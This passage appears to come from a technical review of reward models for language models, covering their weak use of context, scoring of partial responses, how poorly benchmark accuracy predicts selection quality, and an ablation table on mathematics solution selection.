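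Other tests also suggest that models make poor use of context. *LongRM* (2025) reports that reward models did well with less than 1,000 tokens of context but all fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave personalised reward models examples of a user's past choices, then swapped the chosen and rejected labels. The predictions rarely changed, although they should depend on which response the user chose. A developer who checks only that a context block is present would miss this problem, but could detect it by changing the block's contents and checking whether the scores change.

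Some context also contains too little information, however well the model uses it. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), examples of which response a user chose aren't enough for a model to adapt to new kinds of preference, but adding how long the user took to choose helps. A quick choice plausibly indicates a strong preference, and the comparisons about Pell Grants lacked information about the strength of preferences.

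Training can recover much of the accuracy lost when the end of a response is missing. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven standard reward models that were 84% to 94% accurate on complete responses. Given only the first half of each response, they were 48% to 60% accurate, close to guessing. His method adds two penalties during training, one for differences between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for differences between neighbouring scores. Each intermediate score then approximates the average final score given the text so far. The method raised accuracy on half-responses to between 58% and 89%, with almost no loss on complete ones, although one of the smaller models improved by only about five points on half-responses.

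That average depends on how the policy tends to finish its responses, so it can become wrong when the policy changes. It also gives no worst-case protection, since a response that starts well may have a harmful ending that the policy rarely writes.

Accuracy on fixed pairs of responses may be a poor guide to selection. Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning, then compared the quality of the results with each model's accuracy on their benchmark. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37. These were higher than the correlations for the earlier benchmarks they tried, but with only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

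In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the input to reward models that choose among solutions to mathematics problems, then checked whether the chosen solutions were correct. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's printed averages don't match those scores.

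| Input to the reward model | Qwen solutions, best of 16 | Llama solutions, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Complete input | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Question removed | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| First half of each solution removed | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Second half of each solution removed | 65.5% | 32.6% |
| Question from a different problem | 64.5% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor and conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is consistent. The effect is small for the Qwen solutions, but for the Llama solutions it removes 29% of the gain from selection. Solutions often repeat the numbers in the question, so the reward model may be able to reconstruct much of what is missing. Giving the reward model a wrong question instead removes nearly all of the gain for the Qwen solutions and all of it for the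 Llama solutions, where the selected solutions are slightly less accurate than a single solution taken without selection.
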